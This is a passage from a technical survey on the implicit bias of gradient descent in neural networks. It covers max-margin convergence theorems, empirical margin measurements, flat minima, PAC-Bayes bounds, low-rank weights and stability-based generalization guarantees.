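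A general method for finding these global minima in ordinary networks would also reach a near-maximum margin on every data set, which Wang and Pilanci showed to be NP-hard. Weight decay can still help in practice. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples, starting from large random weights, with weight decay (λ = 0.0005) and without it. Both the normalized margin and the test accuracy were higher with weight decay.

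Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with weight decay gets close to a global minimum of the unpenalized squared loss. Their networks have residual connections and analytic activations, so the proof does not cover ReLU networks. One layer must have more weights than the number of examples times the input dimension. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is over 153 million weights. Their bound on test error combines errors from the data, the optimization and the variation of the learned function, and does not use a margin.

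Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li for smooth models trained with AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. AdamW's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a cap on the largest coordinate, and this cap matches the norm of sign descent. The result does not show that these points are global minima.

### Large steps

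Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the iterates move away once η exceeds 2/h. Neural network training often runs near this limit, known as the edge of stability, where the loss rises and falls from step to step but still declines over longer periods. Proofs that require the loss to fall at every step don't apply there.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) analyses linear predictors, for which the limit direction is the same for any fixed step size. For example, the inputs (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −0.5), both labelled +1, have maximum-margin direction (1, 0) and margin 0.1. When gradient descent starts from zero on the average logistic loss with a step size of 100, the predictor misclassifies the two inputs in turn, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 8.6 in three steps. After 14 steps the predictor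 classifies both inputs correctly, the loss is 0.004 and the margin is 73% of the maximum. With a step size of 1, the loss falls smoothly but takes about 25,000 steps to reach 0.004.

The exponential loss has the same limit theory as the logistic loss but is much less stable when steps are large. On the same data, with a step size of only 10, it reaches about 10^123 after three steps. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so one mistake causes a bounded correction. With the exponential loss, the correction grows exponentially with the size of the mistake.

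For networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a smoothed margin rises under gradient descent with any fixed step size η, once the loss is below a small multiple of 1/η. A larger step size therefore requires a lower loss. The network must be twice differentiable, with second derivatives that grow no faster than a fixed power of the norm of the weights. The theorem applies only after the unstable phase of training has ended, and it does not show that this phase ends.

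### Biases, skip connections and normalization

Consider a two-layer network with biases,

f(x) = v·max(0, w·x + b) + a

The output bias a keeps this network from being homogeneous, but if a quadruples when v, w and b double, the output quadruples too. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) build a theory on such unequal scalings in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. In a quasi-homogeneous network, each weight has a rate, and multiplying every weight by c to the power of its rate multiplies the output by c. In the network above, a has rate 1 and the other weights have rate 1/2.

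The class includes ReLU networks with biases, residual connections and normalization layers. A normalization layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a positive constant doesn't change its output, and those weights get rate 0.

Under gradient flow, the limit is a stationary point of an unusual margin problem, in which only the weights with the highest rate count toward the norm. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, these are the weights and biases of the last layer. For the small network above, it is the single number a. Four assumptions matter most:

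- The average exponential loss falls below 1/n at some time, for n training examples.
- The weights converge after rescaling according to their rates.
- The network is quasi-homogeneous, which requires homogeneous activations such as the ReLU in the layers that scale.
- The training data cannot be separated when the highest-rate weights are close to zero.

Kunin and colleagues show that the unequal norm can make a classifier fragile. Their data fill two balls of radius r centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 1. The classifier is linear, but some coordinates of its weight vector are products of several numbers. These coordinates have a lower rate, so they don't count toward the norm. The table gives the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest ball, computed from their formulas for the case where the part of μ in these coordinates has length 0.5.

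| Radius r | Homogeneous model | Quasi-homogeneous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.05 |

As the balls shrink, they become easier to separate, but the quasi-homogeneous classifier ends up closer to them because it relies more heavily on the free coordinates. Below r = 0.5, those coordinates alone can separate the data, and the theorem no longer applies. In the experiments, the model then discarded the weights that count toward the norm and began maximizing a margin over the rest. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that this happens in general.

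Cai and colleagues instead study near-homogeneous networks, which satisfy Euler's identity, θ·∇f = M·f, up to an error that grows more slowly than ‖θ‖^M. In the example with biases, θ·∇f = 2f − a. The error is at most ‖θ‖, while the output can grow like ‖θ‖², so the network is near-homogeneous with M = 2. The class also includes networks with residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU, but excludes networks with normalization layers.

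Training must first reach a stricter form of separation, because the leading part of the output has to outweigh the error. For the example, the average loss must fall below e^(−‖θ‖)/n. With weights of length 10 and 50,000 training examples, this threshold is about 10^(−9), compared with 0.00002 for a homogeneous network. The only case in which Cai and colleagues prove that training reaches the threshold is a two-layer leaky ReLU network with residual connections, trained on symmetric, linearly separable data. They also show that once the loss is below the threshold, gradient flow raises a smoothed margin and the weights converge to a single direction.

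The margin here is that of the homogenized network, the limit of f(cθ)/c^M as c grows. Homogenization removes the output bias a and the skip connections, and turns GELU into ReLU. To prove that the limiting direction is stationary, Cai and colleagues also need the homogenized network to have continuous derivatives. ReLU networks do not have them, so for GELU networks they prove convergence to a direction, but not that the direction is stationary.

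For the small network with biases, the two theories apply to different data sets. Kunin and colleagues assume that the network cannot separate the data without its output bias a, while Cai and colleagues require that it can. A wide network can usually separate the data without a, so the second case is more likely, and all the weights other than a then count in the norm.

Cai and colleagues' class excludes standard transformers, the networks behind language models, because their attention layers combine information from different positions in a text using softmax weights, which are positive and sum to 1 however large the underlying scores are. Attention with a ReLU instead of the softmax qualifies. Kunin and colleagues' definition is more permissive because it places no homogeneity condition on layers with rate 0, so it includes a transformer that normalizes its features before a final linear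 layer. For such a transformer, the norm in their theorem includes only the final layer's weights, and the theorem assumes that all the earlier weights converge.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies attention on a task where the model must find a matching earlier item and copy the associated value. Under explicit technical assumptions about training, it proves that in a minimal attention model trained with squared error, the weights that compute the attention scores grow without bound and align with a maximum-margin separator. Attention then concentrates on the matching item. The separator concerns where the model attends, so the theorem gives no classification margin for a full transformer. Gronich and Vardi list Adam's bias on non-homogeneous networks as future work.

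## Measuring the margins of trained networks

The theorems don't cover many of the networks that people train, and where they do apply, they rarely give the size of the final margin. But anyone with the weights and the training set can measure the margin of a trained network. In published measurements, margins consistently grow as SGD continues after separating the training data. These measurements can't show that a margin is close to the maximum, and how well margins track test error depends heavily on which networks one compares.

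### The procedure

1. Run every training example through the network, with dropout and data augmentation switched off, and record how far the output for the correct class is ahead of the best wrong one.
2. Divide by a measure of the size of the weights. For a plain ReLU network trained by SGD, the length of the weight vector to the power L matches the theory, and so does the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. To compare networks through Bartlett and colleagues' bound, use its product of spectral norms and its correction factor, and also divide by the size of the inputs.
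3. Plot all the normalized margins as a distribution. The smallest one depends on a single example, which may carry a wrong label, while margin bounds tolerate a few examples that fall short. If one network's distribution lies entirely to the right of another's on equally many examples, its bound is lower.
4. Repeat the measurement at checkpoints long after the training accuracy has reached 100%.
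5. Train the same network on random labels and compare.
6. Train the same network with a method that aims directly at a large margin, and see how much larger the margin gets.

The results on Adam in *Watch Your Step* imply that a falling margin in one norm is not evidence against the theory if the network was trained with Adam at a constant learning rate.

A support vector machine solver can compute the maximum margin of a linear classifier, but the maximum margin of a ReLU network is usually unknown. Even approximating it is NP-hard in the worst case, and theorems about training usually guarantee only a stationary direction. The margin of any weights found so far is a lower bound on the maximum. If one run reaches a margin of 0.002 and another run of the same network on the same data reaches 0.01, the first has at most 20% of the maximum. Measurements can thus prove that a network is far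 from the maximum, but not that it is near. The last layer is an exception because, with the earlier layers frozen, it is a linear classifier on fixed features, so its maximum margin can be computed.

### True labels and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues also trained on data sets other than CIFAR10 with identical settings, including a step size of 0.01, and the normalized margins were mostly larger on easier data sets. Margins were generally much larger on MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, than on CIFAR10. When the MNIST labels were random, the margins were generally smaller than those on CIFAR10 with either true or random labels.

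The network's margins on CIFAR100, a similar image collection with 100 classes, were about as small as those on CIFAR10 with random labels. This fits the bound, since the network's test error on CIFAR100 was large. But a network can learn something from CIFAR100 and nothing from random labels, and the margins did not reflect this difference.

During training the weights kept growing while the distribution of normalized margins settled down. Weight decay did not visibly shift it.

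*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) found the same gap between true and random labels in networks that had reached a similar loss. Training on true labels lowered the loss by separating the classes more widely, while training on random labels could lower it only by making the weights larger.

These comparisons change the data and keep the training method fixed, so they say little about how close SGD comes to the maximum.

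### Growth after separation

Lyu and Li tracked the margin for much longer in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST using SGD with batches of 100 and no momentum. They kept biases only in the first layer, which makes the output homogeneous in the weights, and divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalized margin then rose slowly, reaching about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

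They then made the learning rate inversely proportional to the training loss. After each epoch in which the loss fell, they raised the constant of proportionality by 15%. When the loss did not fall, they lowered the constant by 7% and ran the epoch again. With this schedule the margin reached about 0.0012, nearly seven times its earlier value.

The loss ended near 10^(−882), which is too small to represent in 64-bit floating point. Lyu and Li therefore stored its logarithm and computed gradients relative to the loss of the previous epoch. A replication needs a similar method, because otherwise the gradients round to zero and the margin stops growing whether or not the theory is correct.

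| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Share of the final value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.0000565 | 5% | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 0.0000950 | 8% | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.000130 | 11% | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.000461 | 39% | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.00118 | 100% | 99.1% |

The maximum margin is at least 0.00118, so the fourth column gives an upper limit on the share of the maximum reached at each checkpoint. At epoch 38, when the network already classified every training image correctly, its margin was at most 5% of the maximum. In the run with the constant learning rate, the margin was at most about 15% of the maximum after 10,000 epochs. Nobody knows how far the final network's margin was from the maximum.

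The final margin is also much too small for the known bounds to be useful. In Golowich and colleagues' formula, a margin of 0.00118 with four layers, 60,000 examples and inputs of length 1 gives a penalty of about 23. The actual penalty is larger, because MNIST images have length greater than 1 and a convolution written out as a full matrix has a larger Frobenius norm than its filter.

In one of Lyu and Li's experiments, the margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. On CIFAR10, with a version of the VGG-16 network, the margin also kept growing and test accuracy changed only slightly. Lyu and Li left this discrepancy between margin and test error to future work.

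### Networks trained to a chosen margin

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, set the margin directly. They scale all inputs to the same length, use a squared loss that pulls every example's margin towards a target, and rescale each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step. If the loss reaches zero, every training example has exactly the chosen normalized margin. The same method can serve as the control in step 6, since the largest target the network can fit is a lower bound on the maximum normalized margin.

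Using 1,000 MNIST images, they first reproduced Bartlett and colleagues' result without constraints on the weights. The network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalized margins and a test accuracy of 81%, compared with 8.3% for the network trained on random labels. They then fixed the weight norms and gave the random-label network a target 100 times as high as the true-label network's. The random-label network now had the larger margins, but its test accuracy was 10%.

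In another experiment they trained two networks to similar margins on the same 500 correctly labelled images, but one of them also had to fit 1,000 images with random labels. That network had a test accuracy of 35%, and the other had 81%. Any margin bound for 500 examples covers every network with a given margin and norm, including the one that also fitted the random labels. Since that network has a 65% error, the bound can't guarantee an error much below 65% for the better network.

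In experiments that did not try to break the link between margin and test accuracy, Farhang and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights, then the target margin, and then the normalized margin itself. Test accuracy rose with the normalized margin in all three cases, and the three curves nearly coincided. So among networks that ordinary training produces, a larger margin can go with better accuracy, although a large margin by itself guarantees little. A proof that SGD finds a large-margin network would not show which one it finds.

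### Margins as predictors of test error

Two large studies at Google tested whether margins predict the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They reached quite different conclusions, partly because they measured different margins.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measured distances to the decision boundary at the input and at three hidden layers. The exact distance is intractable for a deep network, so they approximated it by the difference between the two competing outputs divided by the length of the gradient of that difference. They divided the result by the spread of the layer's activations and summarized each layer's distribution by five statistics, such as the median and the quartiles. They predicted the generalization gap with a linear regression on the logarithms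 of these 20 numbers. The table gives the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explained, adjusted for the number of statistics.

| Networks | Number | All four layers | Best single layer | Spectrally normalized output margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.44 | not computed |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.95 | not computed |

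Using one statistic per layer instead of five lowered the first column of results to 0.73, 0.53 and 0.80, which is a good reason to keep the whole distribution. But the theorems about SGD do not control these distances in hidden layers, and the regression's coefficients had to be fitted to networks of the same kind.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, criticized that study because its networks could differ widely in training error and did not vary in depth. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 generalization measures. The main set has 2,187 configurations on CIFAR10, with three values for each of seven settings, including depth, batch size and optimizer. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so that differences in loss would not reveal which networks generalized better.

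The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it orders every pair wrongly. One divided by the raw margin, taken at the 10th percentile of the training examples, scored 0.124, so it ordered about 56% of the pairs correctly. It scored well when only the depth changed (0.758) and badly when only the dropout rate changed (−0.593). A bound based on the product of spectral norms, similar to Bartlett and colleagues', scored −0.537, so it ordered about three pairs in four wrongly. The best measure of sharpness, which records how much one can perturb the weights before the training error exceeds 10%, scored 0.484.

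The spectral bound's poor score is more damaging than the raw margin's, because the raw margin is not normalized and all the networks had nearly the same loss. However, Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that this comparison mostly varied training settings and did not systematically vary the data. Bartlett and colleagues did vary the data, and their normalized margins gave a mostly sensible order.

Averages also hide failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from the same collection, using CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

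### The argument from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, infer from such examples that ordinary training with SGD and the cross-entropy loss does not give deep networks large margins, reasoning that if it did, small changes to the input would not cause misclassification so easily. They add that even for linear networks, convergence to the maximum margin is too slow to matter in practice.

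Margin here means the distance in input space from an example to the nearest point with a different prediction. The normalized margin equals this distance only for a linear classifier. For a network, the distance is at least the normalized margin divided by β, where β bounds how fast the normalized output can change as the input moves. A network can therefore have a small normalized margin even if changing its prediction requires a large change to the input.

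This limit supports part of Guo and Zhang's case. With 10,000 examples, Golowich and colleagues' bound is informative only if the margin is at least about a quarter of the largest output that the network's Frobenius norms allow. With a margin that large, flipping the prediction on a training example would take a change at least a quarter of the maximum input length. If much smaller changes can flip a network's predictions on its training examples, its margin is too small for the bound to be informative.

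The argument is consistent with SGD coming close to the maximum normalized margin. That maximum may itself be small, and the weights that achieve it need not maximize the distance. Guo and Zhang survey methods that enlarge the distance directly, for example by penalizing the network's sensitivity to its input. If these methods succeed, they would show that SGD does not maximize the distance, which would not contradict the theorems because they are not about the distance.

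Lyu and Li measured both quantities. They attacked the five networks in the table above with a standard method that searches for the smallest Euclidean change that causes an error. For changes smaller than about 0.3, networks with larger margins withstood the attack on a larger share of the training images. For larger changes, the network from epoch 10,000 was still clearly better than the one from epoch 38. But it was hardly better than the one from epoch 935, and at some sizes no better, although its margin was 2.6 times as large. Lyu and Li suggest that β also changed during training, which would explain why the margin and the distance grew at different rates.

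### Measurements since 2025

Recent measurements on larger networks fit a simple picture less well. In *Position*, a paper on how fragile generalization measures are, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They tracked the path norm divided by the margin. The path norm is calculated by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output, then adding up the products. The ratio is one over a normalized margin, so it should fall if the normalized margin grows.

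With SGD, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and the ratio then drifted downwards. With Adam at the same learning rate, it reached 100% at about epoch 114, and the ratio kept rising. The test errors were similar. With Adam's learning rate lowered to 0.001, the ratio fell rapidly and then rose moderately after separation.

The sign of the trend therefore depends on the optimizer and its settings, which fits Gronich and Vardi's results on Adam's learning-rate schedule. Normalization layers raise a separate problem, because rescaling the weights in front of them doesn't change the predictions. Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to one in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies over time. Both runs compute the same predictor at every step, though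 the weights in the second can be orders of magnitude larger. Dividing the margin by the size of all the weights can therefore give very different values for the same predictor. The norm should be unaffected by such rescaling, as it is in Kunin and colleagues' theory.

Zhang and Louis also propose checking that any measure meant to explain generalization does not drift indefinitely once the training error is zero. The normalized margin in Lyu and Li's experiment fails this check because it drifts as the theory predicts. The margin curve is good evidence for an implicit bias but poor evidence that the bias explained the test accuracy, which was already at its best at the start of the curve.

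In *Position*, which argues for organizing research around testable ideas, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes what we should see if modern networks have a max-margin bias. After the training error reaches zero, the normalized margin in the features of the second-to-last layer should keep growing, and the final classifier should align with the maximum-margin solution. As evidence, the paper cites Lyu and Li's older experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10. Those experiments test the theorems on the kind of networks the theorems describe, which are small, have few bias terms and no normalization layers, and are trained by plain SGD. They are weak evidence about a large network trained with Adam.

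For transformers, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* reports that the margins of its minimal attention model kept increasing over training in a range of settings. With language models, it is also difficult to decide what counts as a margin. One can treat each stretch of text as an input and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as its class. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) notes that the cross-entropy loss then keeps pushing the likelihoods of the top two tokens apart, whereas a loss with a fixed margin stops once the gap reaches that margin.

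*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the outputs for the two most likely tokens in six models, including GPT-2 XL. The median gap was between 0.49 and 0.64, and between 40% and 51% of the positions had a gap below 0.5. At a gap of 0.5, the top token is about 1.65 times as likely as the second. These measurements don't show whether training maximizes a margin, because the study did not divide the gaps by the size of the weights, and the top token is not always the correct one. The theorems also assume that the model separates its training data, which is impossible for ordinary text because the same words can have different continuations.

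## Properties other than the margin that SGD might be shown to favour

Networks trained with SGD may have low test error because of some property other than a large margin. A proof of this would still have to show that SGD reaches solutions with that property and that the property limits test error. Researchers have mainly studied flat minima and low-rank weights as candidates. Other proofs bound the test error by analysing the training run, without identifying such a property.

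### Flat minima and the step size

A minimum is flat when the loss rises slowly around it. Gradient descent with step size η can stay at a minimum only if the curvature there is at most 2/η in every direction, which is the limit behind the edge of stability. SGD obeys the same limit because its random steps average out to the gradient descent step. Meeting the limit is not sufficient for SGD, since batch noise can drive the weights away from a minimum where gradient descent would stay.

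Curvature describes the weights, however, and rescaling one ReLU layer against the next changes it without changing any prediction. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, dealt with this by considering, for each function, the weights that compute it with the least curvature. They studied networks with a single input number, one hidden ReLU layer and the squared loss. Such a network computes a line with kinks. If SGD with step size η can stay at a perfect fit, and no kink lies exactly on a training input, then

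sum over kinks of (size of the slope change × g) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The weight g is large for kinks in the middle of the training inputs and zero for kinks beyond the smallest and largest inputs. The proof shows that the curvature at a perfect fit is at least 1 plus twice the sum on the left. The 1 comes from the output bias, which shifts all the outputs equally. The bound follows because the curvature at a stable fit can't exceed 2/η. If the step size η is above 2, no perfect fit is stable.

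For training inputs at −2, −1, 1 and 2, g is 0.68 at 0 and 0.07 at 1.5. With η = 0.5, a function whose only kink is at 0 can change slope there by at most 2.2, and one whose only kink is at 1.5 can change slope by at most about 21. With η = 0.1, these limits rise to 14 and about 136. Unlike most of the margin theorems for networks, the bound does not depend on the starting weights.

Mulayoff and colleagues also trained a network with gradient descent, then repeated the run but tripled the step size near the minimum. The loss jumped, and training settled on a smoother function that also fit the training data perfectly.

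The theorem is harder to apply to wide networks because very smooth fits tend to have kinks on the training inputs, a case the theorem excludes. A second theorem covers this case, but it adds an error term that is small only when the number of units beyond those the function needs is small compared with the number of examples. Both theorems restrict the function but do not bound its test error, so a further result would have to link the weighted sum to generalization.

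When the data are separable, the curvature of the logistic loss tends to zero as the weights grow, so any fixed step size eventually satisfies the 2/η condition. The condition then stops excluding anything in the late phase of training that the margin theorems describe.

### Error bounds computed around an SGD solution

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used flatness to compute a numerical bound on test error. They replaced the trained network with one that draws new weights for each prediction from a Gaussian distribution Q centred near the SGD solution. If the region around the solution is flat, this noise raises the training error only slightly.

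The bound compares Q with a distribution P that one must choose before seeing the training labels. Let a be the random network's training error and b its test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples,

a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P. It grows when Q moves away from P and when Q becomes much narrower than P. A wide region of good weights near the centre of P therefore gives a small bound.

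Dziugaite and Roy centred P on the network's random starting weights. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with SGD and momentum to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. They then ran a separate optimization, starting from the SGD solution, that adjusted the centre and spread of Q for each weight to minimize the bound.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | Test error of SGD network | Test error of random network | KL | Bound |
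|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | true | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two of 300 | true | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| Three of 600 | true | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 | true | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 | random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

In the first row, the right side of the inequality is about 5,144 / 55,000 = 0.094. The random network's training error was 2.8%, so the largest b that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%. This bound is about five times the true error, but it is still informative, unlike the norm-based bounds that Dziugaite and Roy computed for SGD solutions, which were vacuous. For random labels, the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

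The guarantee covers the random network, not the SGD network, although the SGD weights stayed well inside the region that Q describes. Also, the calculation finds a wide region around one network after training, and no theorem here shows that SGD must end in such a region. We can calculate from the inequality how wide a region would be enough. With 55,000 examples and a training error of 3%, any Q with a KL below about 30,000 gives a bound under 50%. Dziugaite and Roy propose first asking whether SGD finds flat minima, and they suspect that the answer depends on the classes hardly overlapping.

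### Low-rank weights

Low rank is the property with the most complete theorem about training, though only for unusual data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, study two-layer leaky ReLU networks in which only the hidden layer learns. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal, which means that

(shortest input length)² ≥ (3/α³) · R² · n · (largest |x·x′| between two different inputs)

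where α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative numbers, n is the number of examples and R is the ratio of the longest input length to the shortest.

Under this condition, gradient flow from any starting point separates the data and converges to the maximum margin of the trained layer. Hidden units whose output weights have the same sign end up identical, so the weight matrix has rank at most 2. The decision boundary is linear. With equally many units of each sign and α = 0.5, its margin as a linear classifier is at least 75% of the best possible.

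The argument resembles the one for orthogonally separable data. Here every training input contributes to each unit's weights with a coefficient of similar size, so when a unit receives a training input, that input's own contribution outweighs the small contributions of the others. Units with the same output sign therefore have the same pattern of slopes across the training inputs, which makes their weights equal.

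For Gaussian inputs, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly like n², with large constants. At α = 0.5, a hundred training examples need on the order of a hundred million input dimensions.

A second theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps and a smoothed leaky ReLU. It uses the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so tiny singular values barely affect it. At a random start, the stable rank is about as large as the smaller of the width and the input dimension. If the starting weights are small enough, one gradient step reduces it to a constant, and it stays below a constant for the rest of training. This happens because the hidden units align early in training, here in a single step.

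Initialization scale also affects the stable rank outside the theorem's setting. Frei and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units on CIFAR10 with SGD. With TensorFlow's default initialization, the stable rank never fell below 74. With a smaller initialization, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit.

The condition on the data concerns only the inputs, so the theorem holds equally for random labels, and low rank doesn't distinguish learning from memorizing in this setting. The linear boundary helps if the classes are two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, for which a linear classifier is optimal, but every linear classifier has a test error of 50% on four clouds labelled as in the XOR problem.

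The bounds of Ledent and colleagues complete the argument by turning low rank into a guarantee on test error. For classification, they still count the training examples that fall short of a chosen margin, but they depend on the margin's size only through the power p/(p + 2), where p is the index of the Schatten quasi-norm. Halving the margin raises the bound by about 41% at p = 2 and hardly at all near p = 0, where the bound depends on rank. A network with low enough rank can therefore have a useful guarantee even if its margin is small.

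The two results can't yet be combined, because Ledent and colleagues' bound is vacuous wherever Frei and colleagues' theorem applies. For a first layer of rank 2 with d inputs and m hidden units, the bound requires at least on the order of 2(d + m) examples, while the theorem requires fewer than about √d.

The bound is little better for the CIFAR10 network. At p = 2 it measures a layer by its stable rank. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, 512 units and a stable rank of 3.25, it requires roughly 390,000 examples, even without constants and norm factors, while CIFAR10 has 50,000. A smaller p could help if the remaining singular values fall off quickly. Ledent and colleagues assume nothing about how the network was trained, so a proof would still have to show that SGD produces singular values that do so.

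### Guarantees that follow the training run

Some theorems rely on the path SGD takes during training rather than on properties of the solution, as Telgarsky's test-error guarantee for two-layer networks does. One approach uses algorithmic stability. If training on two data sets that differ in one example gives nearly the same weights, no single example matters much, so training and test error must be close.

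For non-convex losses, the difference between the two runs can grow by a factor of 1 + βη at every step, where η is the step size and β bounds the curvature of the loss. Over many steps, these factors multiply to about exp(β × the sum of the step sizes). To keep this polynomial in the number of steps, the usual proofs assume a step size that falls like 1/t, which makes training slow.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by following only the direction of the weights. For a network of degree H, a step of size η on the weights acts on their direction like a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2). Schechtman and Schreuder use the same idea for the margin. Here the weights shrink during training, because the loss is max(0, −label × output) and label noise keeps it positive. For H = 3, steps of order 1/√t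 then act on the direction like steps of order 1/t.

For smooth activations and one example per step, the gap between test and training loss after T steps is of order

T^(b/(b+1)) / n, with b = 4c(M + β/H) / B

B is the lowest loss that any weights of length 1 can reach on the whole distribution, M is the largest loss on a single example, and c ≥ 1 depends on the step sizes. Since M is at least B, b is at least 4. The bound is small only while T is well below n^(1+1/b). For 50,000 examples, that allows at most about 15 passes through the data, ignoring constants. In a worked example from Ma and colleagues, b is about 34 and the limit is 1.4 passes.

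The theorem also assumes that the labels contain noise and that the training loss never falls below B/2. This excludes every network that fits its training data perfectly, so the theorem applies only to networks that the margin theorems leave out. Ma and colleagues show that this kind of result needs the limit on training loss, because the gap is at least B/2 whenever the loss is below B/2.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, cover ordinary fully connected networks of any depth trained on the squared loss. Their proof shows that a wide enough network stays close to gradient descent with the neural tangent kernel, and then carries over known results for the kernel method. The excess error after SGD is at most of order

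n^(−2s/(2s+c)), up to logarithmic factors

where s measures the smoothness of the target function and c, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's class of functions is. No method can achieve a better rate on all problems with the same s and c.

With s = 1/2 and c = 1, the error falls like 1/√n after n steps, a realistic training time of one pass through the data. But the theorem requires an unrealistic width, of order d·n³ for inputs of d numbers, or about 4 × 10^17 units per layer for a data set the size of CIFAR10. Even for the smoothest targets, the required width stays above d·n, which is about 150 million for a data set of that size.

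Much smaller networks may behave the same way. In experiments with gradient descent on a five-dimensional problem, the network's test error moved steadily closer to the kernel's as the width increased from 64 to 512. The activations must be smooth and bounded, like tanh, and the output layer stays fixed. Networks in this regime hardly change their hidden features, and Zhou and colleagues say that proving guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning is an important open problem.

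### Why one regularizer can't explain SGD

The accounts of implicit bias all raise the hope that SGD behaves as if the loss had an added penalty, and that this penalty explains the test error. Two papers tested this hope in stochastic convex optimization, where the expected loss is a convex function of the weights. In that setting, a single pass of SGD over n examples provably comes within order 1/√n of the best expected loss, so one can ask whether any regularizer explains this guaranteed success.

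Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* that no regularizer fixed in advance explains generalization. Their basic construction has two weights and two loss functions, both zero at every point (v, 1) with v ≥ 0. The first loss is half the squared distance to the line where the second coordinate is 1, so gradient descent from (0, 0) goes straight up to (0, 1). The second loss measures distance in a skewed way, so the path first drifts sideways and, with infinitely small steps, ends at (0.19, 1).

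If gradient descent always chose the minimizer with the smallest penalty, the end points of the two runs would have equal penalties, because each minimizes both losses. But a strongly convex penalty, such as the squared length, would then be strictly smaller at the point halfway between them, which also minimizes both losses. So no strongly convex penalty can describe both runs. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to nearly all regularizers.

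They also let the regularizer depend on the data distribution, though not on the sample. When the number of weights is at least proportional to the number of examples, they construct a distribution for which no strongly convex regularizer works. In another construction, for any regularizer, the solutions that match SGD on both training loss and penalty vary so much that matching SGD in this way guarantees nothing about test error. The guaranteed failure is only on the order of 0.00001 for the usual step size.

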